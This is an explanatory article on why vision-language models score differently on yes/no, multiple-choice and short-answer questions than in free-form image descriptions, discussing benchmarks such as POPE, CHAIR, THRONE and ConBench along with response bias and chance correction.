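# Answering Questions and Describing Images: Gaps Between the Two in Multimodal Models

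## Two ways to ask a model what is in an image

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. To test what a model can identify in an image, researchers can ask a closed-form question, which has a fixed or very short set of acceptable answers. They can also ask for a free-form description, for example with "Describe this image in detail", and check what the text contains. The same model may do better in one format than in the other on the same image. The format gap is the difference between its two scores.

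Take a photograph of a kitchen where a red cup stands at the edge of a table. A tester could check that one fact in four ways:

| Format | Request | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is there a red cup on the table? | Yes |
| Multiple choice | What stands at the edge of the table: (A) a blue bowl, (B) a red cup, (C) a knife, (D) nothing? | B |
| Short answer | What colour is the cup on the table? | Red |
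| Description | Describe this image in detail. | Any text that puts a red cup on the table |

Unlike the request for a description, all the closed-form versions give the model information about the image. The yes/no question contains the entire fact, the multiple-choice question lists it among three false alternatives, and the short-answer question reveals that there is a cup.

If the model answers "yes" to the first question, its description may mention the red cup, omit it, or replace it with a blue one. The model may also answer "no" and then describe the cup correctly, so either reply can be the one that is wrong. The two replies can also agree when both are wrong, as when the model answers "no" and describes a bare table.

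Research papers usually call the closed-form format discriminative and the free-form one generative. *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (Suglia, Konstas and Lemon, 2023), a review of 50 datasets, defines a discriminative task as choosing one option from a set of candidates, given an image and some text. In a generative task, the model produces a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which evaluators compare with a target text.

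### How the model produces a reply

Most vision-language models have an image encoder, a connector and a language model. Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts* that the encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. It then updates every vector using the others, so that each carries local detail and some information about the whole scene. The connector, often a single matrix multiplication, converts these vectors into the format the language model takes as input. In the Qwen2.5-VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the converted vectors join the language model's context like any other token's vector.

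Converting an image into visual tokens loses some detail. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore represents a block of 56 by 56 pixels. A cup at the edge of the table may fill only one or two of these blocks.

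The language model then writes its reply one token at a time. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Inference Former*, give the standard formula, which in words is

p(next token | image, request, text so far) = softmax(W × h)

Here h is the hidden state, the vector the model computes for the current position. The matrix W turns h into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

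A few recent models have no separate encoder. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) examined two of them, Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small, in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* and found that the early layers of the language model serve as the encoder. In Gemma-4 12B, the image vectors barely depended on the accompanying text through the first 12 of 48 layers. In a controlled comparison, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found that encoder-free models still trail encoder-based ones on visual understanding.

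With either design, the same model writes both kinds of reply. If the image comes before the request and each position can draw only on what precedes it, the model computes the same thing at the image positions for "Is there a red cup?" as for "Describe this image", so any difference between the replies must arise after those positions.

### One decision or many

A yes/no answer comes down to a single comparison. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, write it as a margin:

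m = log p("Yes" | image, question) − log p("No" | image, question)

The model answers "yes" if m is above zero. The question already names the cup, so the model only has to decide whether the evidence about it favors "yes" or "no."

Han and colleagues calculate the probability of a description by multiplying the probabilities of its successive claims, each conditional on the image, the request and all earlier claims. This process never requires the model to decide whether there is a cup. The model mentions the cup only if, at some step, it generates words leading to it rather than describing the window, the chairs or the light, or ending the text. It can therefore leave out the cup without having judged that there is none.

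What a model mentions in a description depends on how the request is worded. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, used an automatic score of how well text and image match to measure how well a description picks out its image from 5,000 candidates. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and picked out the right image slightly better. A hard limit of 200 characters gave clearly worse results than the request for concision. So a longer description does not guarantee more information, and a fact missing under one instruction may appear under another.

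What a description leaves out also depends on the object. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description through Counterfactual Semantic Saliency*, edited single objects out of 307 photographs and measured how much this changed the meaning of descriptions by 19 models and 227 people. In 57 to 65% of scenes, depending on the model, the object whose removal changed the model's descriptions most was also the most important one for people. Two groups of people agreed in 73% of scenes. The models' descriptions depended more than people's on an object's size and how close it was to the centre. The study measured changes in whole descriptions and did not count mentions, so it is indirect evidence about omissions, but it suggests that models may be more likely to leave out a small cup at the edge of a picture.

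Any model that writes token by token conditions each claim in a caption on the ones before it, whereas a one-word answer has no earlier claims to build on. In 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, Han and colleagues found that 4.12% of the objects named in the first claim were not in the image. The share rose to 17.92% from the fourth claim on. Part of the rise may be because captions tend to open with the main and easiest object. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate length from context. They cropped images to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for further details. Both changes moved the invented objects to earlier positions in the reply. They attribute this to the model continuing after it runs out of things it can recognise. Both studies used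 older models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

### Capability and use

A model has the capability to report a cup in an image if some prompt can get it to mention the cup. It uses that capability if it mentions the cup when the task calls for it, without being asked about the cup specifically. For example, a blind person might ask for a description of a table before reaching across it. The cup is relevant, but the person has no reason to suspect it is there and so wouldn't know to ask about it.

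"Under some prompt" is a generous standard, because the yes/no question already contains the fact and a model that answers "yes" to everything would pass. Evidence of a capability therefore has to include correct "no" answers about cups that are not there. The standard for use depends on the prompt. A request for a five-word caption hardly calls for mentioning the cup, and a request for every detail does. "Describe this image" falls somewhere in between, so people can reasonably disagree about which omissions count as failures.

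*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws a related distinction between capabilities, which are what a system can do, and propensities, which are what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats capabilities as monotonic, meaning that more capability brings more success, whereas a propensity can have an ideal range. The tendency to mention details looks like a propensity, since a model with too little of it omits the cup and one with too much fills the description with trivia and guesses. The same paper warns that evaluations often confuse propensity with capability when the situations vary in difficulty. For example, a model may leave out the cup because it was too small to make out, not because the model tends to omit such details. Only a closed-form question about the same cup in the same image can help distinguish these explanations.

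The distinction matters to anyone who infers a model's behaviour from its question-answering scores. The ADeLe Team's *ADELE technical blog* points out that relying on aggregate benchmark scores means assuming that test conditions match deployment conditions. A buyer makes this assumption if they learn that a model answers 90% of object questions correctly and then expect its descriptions to include 90% of the objects.

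### Omission, contradiction and hallucination

An omission is a true fact that the description leaves out. The model may still answer a question about that fact correctly. A contradiction occurs when an answer and a description cannot both be true, such as when the model says "yes" when asked whether there is a red cup but describes a bare table. At least one of the two replies must be wrong, but the contradiction does not show which. A hallucination is a statement that something is in the image when it is not, such as a vase beside the cup.

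*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) reports a test on generated images that violate common sense. When asked whether one of the images showed a normal scene, a model answered "yes" but then explained its answer by calling the image "not typical".

Papers use these terms differently. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) uses "omission hallucination" for a wrong "no" to the question "Is there a spoon in the image?" Under the definitions above, that is a wrong closed-form answer, because it is a false statement about the spoon rather than an omission. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a paper on training captioners, "contradiction" means a conflict between the model's caption and one written by a person.

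It is useful to count types of error separately. Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, had annotators correct descriptions of 196 short video clips by six recent models and tag each error by type, including "important omission" and "factual error". Models whose overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable differed sharply in what they got wrong. The same study shows that a description's format can hide errors. Annotators recorded mistakes about camera work in 2.7% of descriptions when they read the overall summary, and in 12.8% when they read the accompanying timeline, which had a camera field for each segment. Khedia and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the field itself, since a summary can avoid errors about the camera by not mentioning it.

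### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of a description's claims that are true. Recall is the share of the facts on a checklist that the description states, which is also its coverage of that list. Say the checklist for the kitchen has eight facts. A description makes five claims, of which four are on the list and the fifth is the invented vase. Precision is 4/5 = 0.80 and recall is 4/8 = 0.50. The F1 score combines the two:

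F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / 1.30 ≈ 0.62

A longer description with ten claims, seven on the list and three invented, has a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.78. Its F1 is higher than the shorter description's, even though it contains three times as many hallucinations. Which description is better depends on what the reader needs it for.

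The example treats every claim outside the list as false. Real checklists are incomplete, so *ClaimDiff-RL* counts an extra claim as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it. The opposite mistake is to count a missing fact as a hallucination, which *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) argues would favor wordy models, since they cover more of any list simply by making more claims. A single grade also hides the trade-off between hallucinations and missing facts. When *ClaimDiff-RL* trained captioners on such a grade, they hallucinated less, but their captions became shorter and left out more facts.

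### Guessing and response bias

A closed-form question can be answered correctly by luck, which hardly ever happens with a description. To compare the formats, one has to take the luck out. Assume that a model has the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives the chance correction:

s = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

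An accuracy of 75% becomes 0.50 with two options and 0.67 with four. A model at chance gets zero.

Models seldom guess evenly, though. They may rule out one option and guess among the others, or give one answer more often than the rest. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes a useful check in which three models were asked the same questions without the images. Some of the scores that held up came from a model giving the same answer every time, which happened to match the most frequent label.

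Such a preference for one answer, whatever the image shows, is a response bias. A model that always says "yes" makes no use of the image, but it can still score well. If 50 of 100 questions are about objects that are present and 50 are about absent ones, its accuracy is 50% and its chance-corrected score is zero. If 80 of the 100 objects are present, its accuracy is 80% and its corrected score is 0.60. If a tester asks only about objects that are present, the model scores 100%, and every object missing from its descriptions would seem to be one it can recognize but didn't mention.

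F1 does not reveal the bias either. With "yes" as the positive answer, always answering "yes" on the balanced set gives a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Han and colleagues report a similar case on a benchmark with equal numbers of present and absent objects. One method for adjusting the output of MiniGPT-4, another model from 2023, had an accuracy of 52.57% and an F1 of 67.78, which together imply that about 97% of its replies counted as "yes". Another method had a similar accuracy, 55.67%, but its F1 was only 21.12, which implies that about 6% of its replies counted as "yes".

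The direction of the bias varies between models. According to *VaPR* (2025), LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" even where "no" was correct, while versions retrained by its researchers leaned towards "no". Text-only language models showed a moderate preference for "no" in *RBCorr* (2026). It is also not always clear what the preference is for. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which deals with moral questions in text, points out that a yes/no reply merges the verdict, the answer word and that word's position in the prompt into one token, and it varies each independently to separate them. For the cup, a tester could ask both "Is there a cup on the table?" and "Is the table free of cups?", and swap the order in which the prompt offers "yes" and "no". A model that answers "yes" to both questions contradicts itself, so its first "yes" is weak evidence that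 it can report the cup.

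## Object presence: yes/no questions against descriptions

An object's presence is the easiest visual fact to check in both answers and descriptions. Most tests use COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked objects from 80 classes, such as person, chair and dog. CHAIR (2018) and THRONE (2024) check which objects a model's descriptions get right, while POPE (2023) uses yes/no questions about one object at a time.

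### CHAIR: matching words in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) to count objects that a caption names and the image lacks. A program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. A special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program compares the resulting classes with the objects in the image and computes two scores, for which lower is better:

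CHAIR-i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-s = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIR lists the objects in an image by combining COCO's labels with captions that people wrote for the same photograph. With only one of the two sources, it counted true mentions as hallucinations. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, though people write "table" for both, and human captions leave out much of what is in a picture.

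Among the captioning systems of 2018, which wrote a single sentence per image, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object.

CHAIR does not penalize omissions, so a model can improve its score by describing less. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends reporting F1 next to it for this reason. In *SDCD*, Xia, Wang and Li (2026) changed how LLaVA-1.5 chooses its tokens. CHAIR-s fell from 55.6% to 18.6%, but F1 fell slightly, from 72.2 to 70.7. Since a larger share of the mentioned objects was real, the captions must have covered fewer of the objects present.

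### POPE: asking about one object at a time

By 2023 models were writing whole paragraphs, and their CHAIR scores depended heavily on the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found that 10.5% of the objects the first LLaVA mentioned were hallucinated when they asked for "a short caption", compared with 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description".

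In their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), they ask a model questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and check its answer for "yes" or "no". They took 500 COCO images with more than three annotated objects and asked six questions about each, three about objects that were present and three about absent ones. The test has three versions, which differ in how they picked the absent objects. The random version uses randomly chosen objects, the popular version uses the most frequent objects in the dataset, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear together with the objects in the image. A typical adversarial question would be "Is there a fork?" for an image of a laid table without one.

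The first results, in percent, are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model (2023) | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, adversarial | Share of "yes", adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 74.4 | 69.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| LLaVA | 54.4 | 50.8 | 99.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3 | 50.7 | 98.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |

The bottom three models answered "yes" to nearly everything, so their scores say very little about what they could recognise.

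The same bias undermines one of the arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues tried four wordings of each request on LLaVA and found that the POPE score varied much less than CHAIR-i, with a standard deviation of 0.78 points of F1 against 3.22 points. But LLaVA's four F1 scores ranged from 66.7 to 68.7, hardly above the score for always answering "yes" on a balanced test. The score was stable because the answers hardly depended on the question. InstructBLIP would have been a better model for this test.

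### Do the two formats agree about the same object?

Li and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers match its captions. They used only InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, the two models with a reasonable balance of "yes" and "no" answers. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445, and 5 of them appeared in its captions. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned 664 objects, and it answered "yes" about all of them. MiniGPT-4's captions mentioned 1,034, and it answered "yes" about 961, or 93%.

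The MiniGPT-4 figures seem inconsistent. The model failed to answer "yes" about 73 objects it had mentioned, but only 5 of the objects it answered "no" about were in its captions. The paper does not explain the difference. The two counts may cover different objects, or some replies may have contained neither "yes" nor "no".

The agreement is real, but much of it is to be expected. Most objects that a decent model denies are absent, and InstructBLIP's short captions, which average eight words, have little room to mention them anyway. The check also ignores objects that the model affirms but doesn't mention in its captions. One version of POPE has 3,000 questions, so with 1,303 denials, InstructBLIP would have affirmed about 1,700 objects. If it captioned the same 500 images, its captions left out at least 1,000 of those.

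Longer descriptions produce more disagreement with yes/no answers. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 images in detail, used a language model to extract the objects, and asked LLaVA whether each one was in the image. It answered "no" for roughly 10% of the objects it had mentioned. In these cases, a combination of three object detectors usually supported the "no".

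Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, asked a model only about the objects it had hallucinated in its captions, and deleted each one it correctly denied. This lowered CHAIR-s by 13 points, to 36.0%, and CHAIR-i from 14.3% to 9.3%. The CHAIR-i figures imply that the model denied a little under two fifths of its hallucinated objects and answered "yes" about the rest. A model that always answers "no" would have had every hallucination removed, and the experiment doesn't show how many correctly described objects this model would also have denied.

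*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) calls this pattern a "behavior consistency gap" and suggests that yes/no questions are easier. That explanation fits LLaVA-1.5 but not the first LLaVA, which could hardly answer such questions.

### THRONE: language models as readers

CHAIR's word matching works badly on long texts. In an example from *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024), a model described a fruit stall as an inviting sight for shoppers. CHAIR matched "shoppers" to the class "person" and counted a hallucination, although the text did not describe anyone as being in the picture. It also counted "toilet seat" as a chair.

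They replaced the word list with reader models, language models that see only the description and decide what it states. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model under test describes each of 5,000 COCO images in reply to "Describe this image in detail."
2. Three sizes of FLAN-T5, an openly available language model, read each description and answer whether it places a given object in the image. They do this for all 80 classes and with three wordings of the question, which gives nine answers per class and description.
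3. An answer counts only if all nine agree. Otherwise the researchers drop that pair of description and class. This removed between 2.4% and 3.6% of pairs for most models, and 8.5% for the worst.
4. They compare the remaining answers with COCO's labels. They compute precision and recall for each class and average over the classes, so that very common ones such as "person" don't dominate.

The main score is F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

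F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

From a manual check of 165 descriptions, Kaul and colleagues estimate that THRONE misjudges 4.3% of objects and CHAIR 8.8%. Many of THRONE's mistakes come from COCO's definitions. For example, COCO's class "tv" includes computer monitors, but a language model that reads about a monitor will answer that there is no TV.

The THRONE paper also extends POPE. Across all its versions, the original POPE asks about at most 12 of the 80 classes for any one image. The extension, POPE-C (for "complete"), asks about all 80 classes in all 5,000 images, for a total of 400,000 yes/no questions. THRONE checks the same image-class pairs in the descriptions, so the two can serve as a paired test.

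### Why the rankings barely match

Kaul and colleagues ranked 11 models by each measure and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. THRONE's ranking had a correlation of 0.2 with POPE's and 0.4 with POPE-C's. These results look hard to reconcile with the near-perfect agreement that Li and colleagues found.

However, the two results measure different things. The consistency check measures whether a model's yes/no answer about an object matches its own caption, while the correlation measures whether models that do well in one format also do well in the other. A model that answers "yes" to every question would pass the consistency check perfectly, because it never denies an object that appears in its captions. It would still score at chance on POPE, and its descriptions could be good or bad. Li and colleagues left out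 models that behaved like this, but the 11 models behind the correlation included some with a strong bias.

Omissions also make the rankings differ. THRONE's score falls when a description leaves out an object, while the consistency check counts only objects the model mentioned or denied. Two models could both affirm everything they mention, even if one mentions twice as many objects as the other.

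Eleven models are too few to distinguish no correlation from a fairly strong one. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.2, and about −0.3 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.4. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the approximation treats the models as independent and three of them are versions of LLaVA.

The abstract of *THRONE* goes further and calls the two kinds of hallucination "often anti-correlated", but both reported coefficients are positive. The claim seems to rest on three models and their successors, with the newer version generally doing better on POPE and worse on THRONE. For MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA-Adapter, the drop in F0.5 was less than one point. Only LLaVA fell clearly, from 76.5 for version 1.3 to 66.8 for version 1.5. On Objects365, a second dataset rarely used to train such models, LLaVA-v1.5 scored higher than v1.3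 (48.4 against 45.9), MiniGPT-v2 scored higher than MiniGPT-4, and the two Adapters tied. The weak correlation is a reason not to infer description quality from a POPE score, but there is little evidence that progress in one format harms the other.

### LLaVA-v1.3: a "yes" bias that hides ability

LLaVA-v1.3 had a recall of 98.4% and a precision of 58.0% on POPE. On a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, this means it answered "yes" for nearly all the present ones and about 71% of the absent ones.

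On POPE-C, the model's precision was 7.7% and its recall was 99.2%. If an image contained 3 of the 80 classes, the model would answer "yes" for about 39 classes and be wrong about 36 of them. That is just under half of the 77 absent classes, so the model was no more prone to a false "yes" than on POPE. Its precision was so much lower because POPE-C asks about many more absent objects. The choice of classes affects scores for descriptions too. When Kaul and colleagues scored descriptions only on classes sampled in POPE's way, F0.5 rose by 11 to 12 points on average. Precision on THRONE can therefore be compared directly with precision on POPE-C, but not with precision on POPE.

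In its descriptions, the same model had a precision of 79.9% and a recall of 65.3%. For an image with three objects, this means about two correct mentions and half a false one on average, compared with 36 false answers to the yes/no questions. The descriptions left out about a third of the objects, but the objects they mentioned clearly depended on the image. The yes/no answers alone would suggest that the model could barely tell what was in a picture. Here the descriptions are better evidence of what the model can recognise than the closed-form questions usually used to test it.

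### Training a model to list objects first

Kaul and colleagues then tried to improve both formats at once. They took the image conversations that LLaVA had trained on and put an extra task before each one, which was to list objects with their rough positions on a three-by-three grid. The list also included six classes marked "absent", chosen because they often appear together with the objects in the image. In use, the retrained model first wrote such a list and then answered the question or described the image. The table gives precision and recall in percent:

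| Model | Descriptions (THRONE) | POPE | POPE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.3, original | 79.9 / 65.3 | 58.0 / 98.4 | 7.7 / 99.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.3, with listing | 86.2 / 67.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 | 13.8 / 50.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, original | 69.9 / 56.4 | 81.9 / 90.8 | 58.7 / 85.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, with listing | 86.1 / 77.0 | 89.8 / 83.7 | 64.5 / 86.1 |

For LLaVA-v1.3, the largest effect was on the "yes" bias. The share of absent objects that it affirmed on POPE fell from about 71% to 17%, but the model then missed half of the objects that were present on POPE-C. For LLaVA-v1.5, the descriptions improved most, with precision up 16 points and recall up 21, while F1 on POPE hardly changed (86.1 to 86.7).

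The researchers also tested the retrained LLaVA-v1.5 without letting it write the list first. Its descriptions kept almost all of the gain in recall and a little over half of the gain in precision. On POPE, its F1 of 84.8 was slightly below the original model's. So the training alone improved the descriptions, and writing the list first improved them further, perhaps because the model had already written down what was absent. Some of the gain may be specific to these tests, since the training lists drew heavily on the same 80 COCO classes that THRONE and POPE check. Few other training remedies have scores for both formats on the same images.

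### Length or context?

Longer descriptions contain more hallucinations, and part of the increase is plain arithmetic. If each mentioned object has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, then a caption with n objects contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.10, this is 27% for three objects and 57% for eight. Longer captions therefore raise CHAIR-s, but not CHAIR-i, even if each mention is as reliable as before. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, asking MiniGPT-4 for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption" made its captions almost five times as long. CHAIR-s more than tripled, from 9.5% to 31.5%, while CHAIR-i rose from 6.7% to 9.2%. Most of the apparent deterioration came from mentioning more objects, but individual mentions also became somewhat less reliable.

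It is less clear why they do. Zheng and colleagues argue from experiments with cropped images and longer prompts that the cause is context rather than length itself. On their account, the model has to stay consistent with the text so far, avoid repeating it and still produce a complete description, which gets harder as recognisable objects run out. They also gave the models five different prompts for each image. Only about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in just one of the five replies, so the errors are mostly not random, and something about the image repeatedly leads the models to the same wrong objects.

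Their measure divides an object's position by the length of the reply, so it shows where hallucinations occur but not how many there are. If a cropped image leads to a shorter reply, that alone can shift the relative positions. A more direct test would hold the number of words fixed, vary the context and count the hallucinated objects.

Other evidence suggests that the preceding text contributes to hallucination. In 2018 Rohrbach and colleagues trained a language model to predict the next word of a caption without seeing the image. Captioning systems that hallucinated more tended to make errors that this model would also have predicted. Sun and colleagues fed one of LLaVA-1.5's captions back to the model without the image and found that the probabilities of many tokens hardly changed. They showed this for only one picture, so the result illustrates the idea more than it supports it.

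The link between length and hallucination persists in newer models. *HalluCXR* (2026), a chest X-ray benchmark, tested several models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A randomly chosen hallucinated response from Gemini is longer than a randomly chosen clean one about 90% of the time. For short answers to targeted questions, length did not predict hallucination. The link may not be causal, since a complicated X-ray could lead to both longer text and more errors.

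A yes/no question removes both the length of a description and the text that precedes each object mention. This may be why LLaVA-1.5 can answer "no" when asked about some of the objects it has just hallucinated, but the experiments so far can't separate the effect of length from that of the preceding text.

### Newer models

Vo notes that researchers commonly report CHAIR and POPE together because no single measure has become standard. These comparisons often use old models. For example, *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026) compares the formats on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023.

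Recent work on these old models shows that CHAIR can improve greatly while POPE barely changes. Chen and colleagues trained the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B on preferences between its own captions. Its CHAIR-s fell from 44.8% to 5.4%, while its F1 on POPE rose only from 86.67 to 87.26. On a separate benchmark, AMBER, the share of annotated objects that its descriptions covered fell only from 50.9% to 47.6%, so the model had not simply stopped describing things.

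For newer models, the yes/no scores and the description scores come from different studies. Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 88.91 on POPE for Qwen3-VL-8B, but no score for its descriptions. Xia and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on POPE and found a bias towards "no", the opposite of the early LLaVA's. In the random version its precision was 98.4% and its recall 64.5%, so it answered "no" about more than a third of the objects that were present. It may still be able to recognise them, since *VaPR* found a "yes" bias in the same model on other questions. The test conditions also matter, as LLaVA-1.5 had a recall of 72% in Xia and colleagues' study and 91% in *THRONE*.

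Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL's descriptions on AMBER. Of the objects it mentioned, 6.6% were hallucinated, compared with 11.2% for LLaVA-1.5. It also covered more of the annotated objects, 71.8% compared with 50.2%. Yet 50.3% of its descriptions contained at least one hallucination, slightly more than LLaVA-1.5's 47.9%. Qwen2-VL's descriptions were about as likely to contain a mistake because it mentioned more objects, which offset its lower hallucination rate per object.

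## One fact in four formats: the ConBench experiment

POPE-C and THRONE together compare yes/no answers with descriptions, but only for the presence of common objects. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConBench, which covers many more kinds of fact and adds two formats. ConBench applies the idea of generator-validator consistency to images. A model is consistent in this sense when what it produces agrees with what it judges correct when asked to check.

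ConBench has 1,000 images. Each comes with three questions about one fact (true/false, four-option multiple choice and short answer) and a request for a caption. The researchers picked the images by hand from four existing benchmarks, which supplied one question per image. GPT models wrote the other two questions, and people reviewed them. "Yes" is the right answer to half of the true/false questions, and the right multiple-choice answers are split evenly among the four letters, so a model that always gives the same reply scores 50% on true/false and 25% on multiple choice. Half of the items test perception, such as counting or reading text, 26% require reasoning, for example about code, and 24% require knowledge, for example of landmarks or chemistry.

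### From one image to two scores

One of the items is about a picture of three laptops:

| Format | Request | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | Are there three laptops in the picture? | Yes |
| Multiple choice | Choose the number of laptops: one (A), two (B), three (C) or four (D) | C |
| Short answer | How many laptops are depicted? | 3 |
| Caption | Describe the picture "with accurate object count information" | No fixed answer |

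The first score, ConScore[D] (for "discriminative"), is the share of images for which a model gets all three questions right. The second, ConScore[C], measures how often the model's answers agree with the caption, averaged over the three question types. GPT-4 is given the caption, one of the questions and the model's answer, and decides whether the answer is correct according to the caption. The researchers checked a sample of GPT-4's verdicts by hand and found 95% correct.

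Suppose an image shows three laptops. One model answers the three questions correctly, with "yes", "C" and "3", but its caption describes two laptops on a desk. It gets the point for ConScore[D], although none of its answers agrees with the caption. Another model answers "no", "B" and "2" and writes the same caption. It gets no point for ConScore[D], but it gets full marks for agreement even though all four replies are wrong, because ConScore[C] never compares the caption with the image.

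The caption request also reveals what is being tested. In the laptop item, it asks for counts. For a picture of a logo, it repeats the short-answer question, "What is the word in the referenced logo?" These captions are therefore poor evidence of what a model would mention in reply to "Describe this image in detail", and they probably omit the tested fact less often than such replies would.

### The results in 2024

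Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models, all of them now old. The table shows half of them, in percent:

| Model | ConScore[D] | Agreement, true/false | Agreement, multiple choice | Agreement, short answer | ConScore[C] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.7 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 66.1 | 62.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.0 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4V | 29.2 | 51.2 | 56.5 | 59.1 | 55.6 |
| InternVL-v1.2P-40B | 34.7 | 49.8 | 55.5 | 55.8 | 53.7 |
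| MiniGemini-34B | 23.0 | 56.8 | 48.0 | 44.1 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 27.7 | 46.0 | 52.2 | 46.8 | 48.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 16.6 | 39.2 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 38.4 |

Even the best model got all three questions right for little more than a third of the images. GPT-4o had the highest agreement between its answers and its own captions, 62.2%.

In the ConBench experiment, accuracy falls as the number of possible answers grows, from true/false to multiple choice to short answer. In 11 of the 14 models, agreement between answers and captions is lowest for true/false questions and highest for short-answer questions. Models with more accurate answers also have answers that agree more with their captions, with correlations above 0.85 for every question type.

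### How much of the accuracy gap is guessing?

GPT-4o scored 89.2% on true/false perception items, 79.4% on multiple choice and 64.4% on short answers. (The paper's running text gives 61.7% for short answers, but that is GPT-4V's score.) Correcting for guessing lowers the first two scores to 78.4 and 72.5. Short answers are hard to guess, so their score stays at 64.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks from 24.8 points to 14.0.

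On the harder items, the correction changes the order:

| GPT-4o, raw → corrected | True/false | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 89.2 → 78.4 | 79.4 → 72.5 | 64.4 |
| Reasoning | 71.8 → 43.6 | 62.8 → 50.4 | 44.9 |
| Knowledge | 64.7 → 29.4 | 61.7 → 48.9 | 39.7 |

On knowledge questions, 11 of the 14 models score lowest on true/false among the three formats when scores are corrected for guessing. The claim that more possible answers make a question harder holds for raw accuracy, but much of the difference comes from how often guesses succeed.

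A cleaner test of the claim keeps the question and adds wrong options one at a time. *CLEAR* (2026) does this with medical exam questions and text-only models. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one exam fell from 75.4% with one wrong option to 56.3% with four. After chance correction, it fell only from 51 to 45. In *AgMMU* (2025), a benchmark of agricultural images, GPT-4o lost between 5 and 10 points when the number of options rose from four to six. The lower odds of guessing correctly would alone lower a model's score by 3.3 points if it guessed on 40% of the questions, and by 8.3 points if it guessed on all of them. Extra options can therefore reduce accuracy somewhat beyond their effect on guessing, perhaps because each one is another chance to include a tempting mistake.

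### Are the three questions equally hard?

The format may not explain the remaining 14 points on GPT-4o's perception items either. ConBench marks short answers by comparing spelling. It counts the single-character edits needed to turn the reply into the correct answer, divides by the length of the longer one, and subtracts the result from 1. Replies that score above 0.4 count as right. If the correct answer is "corridor", a reply of "hallway" scores 0 and is marked wrong, although it is a good answer.

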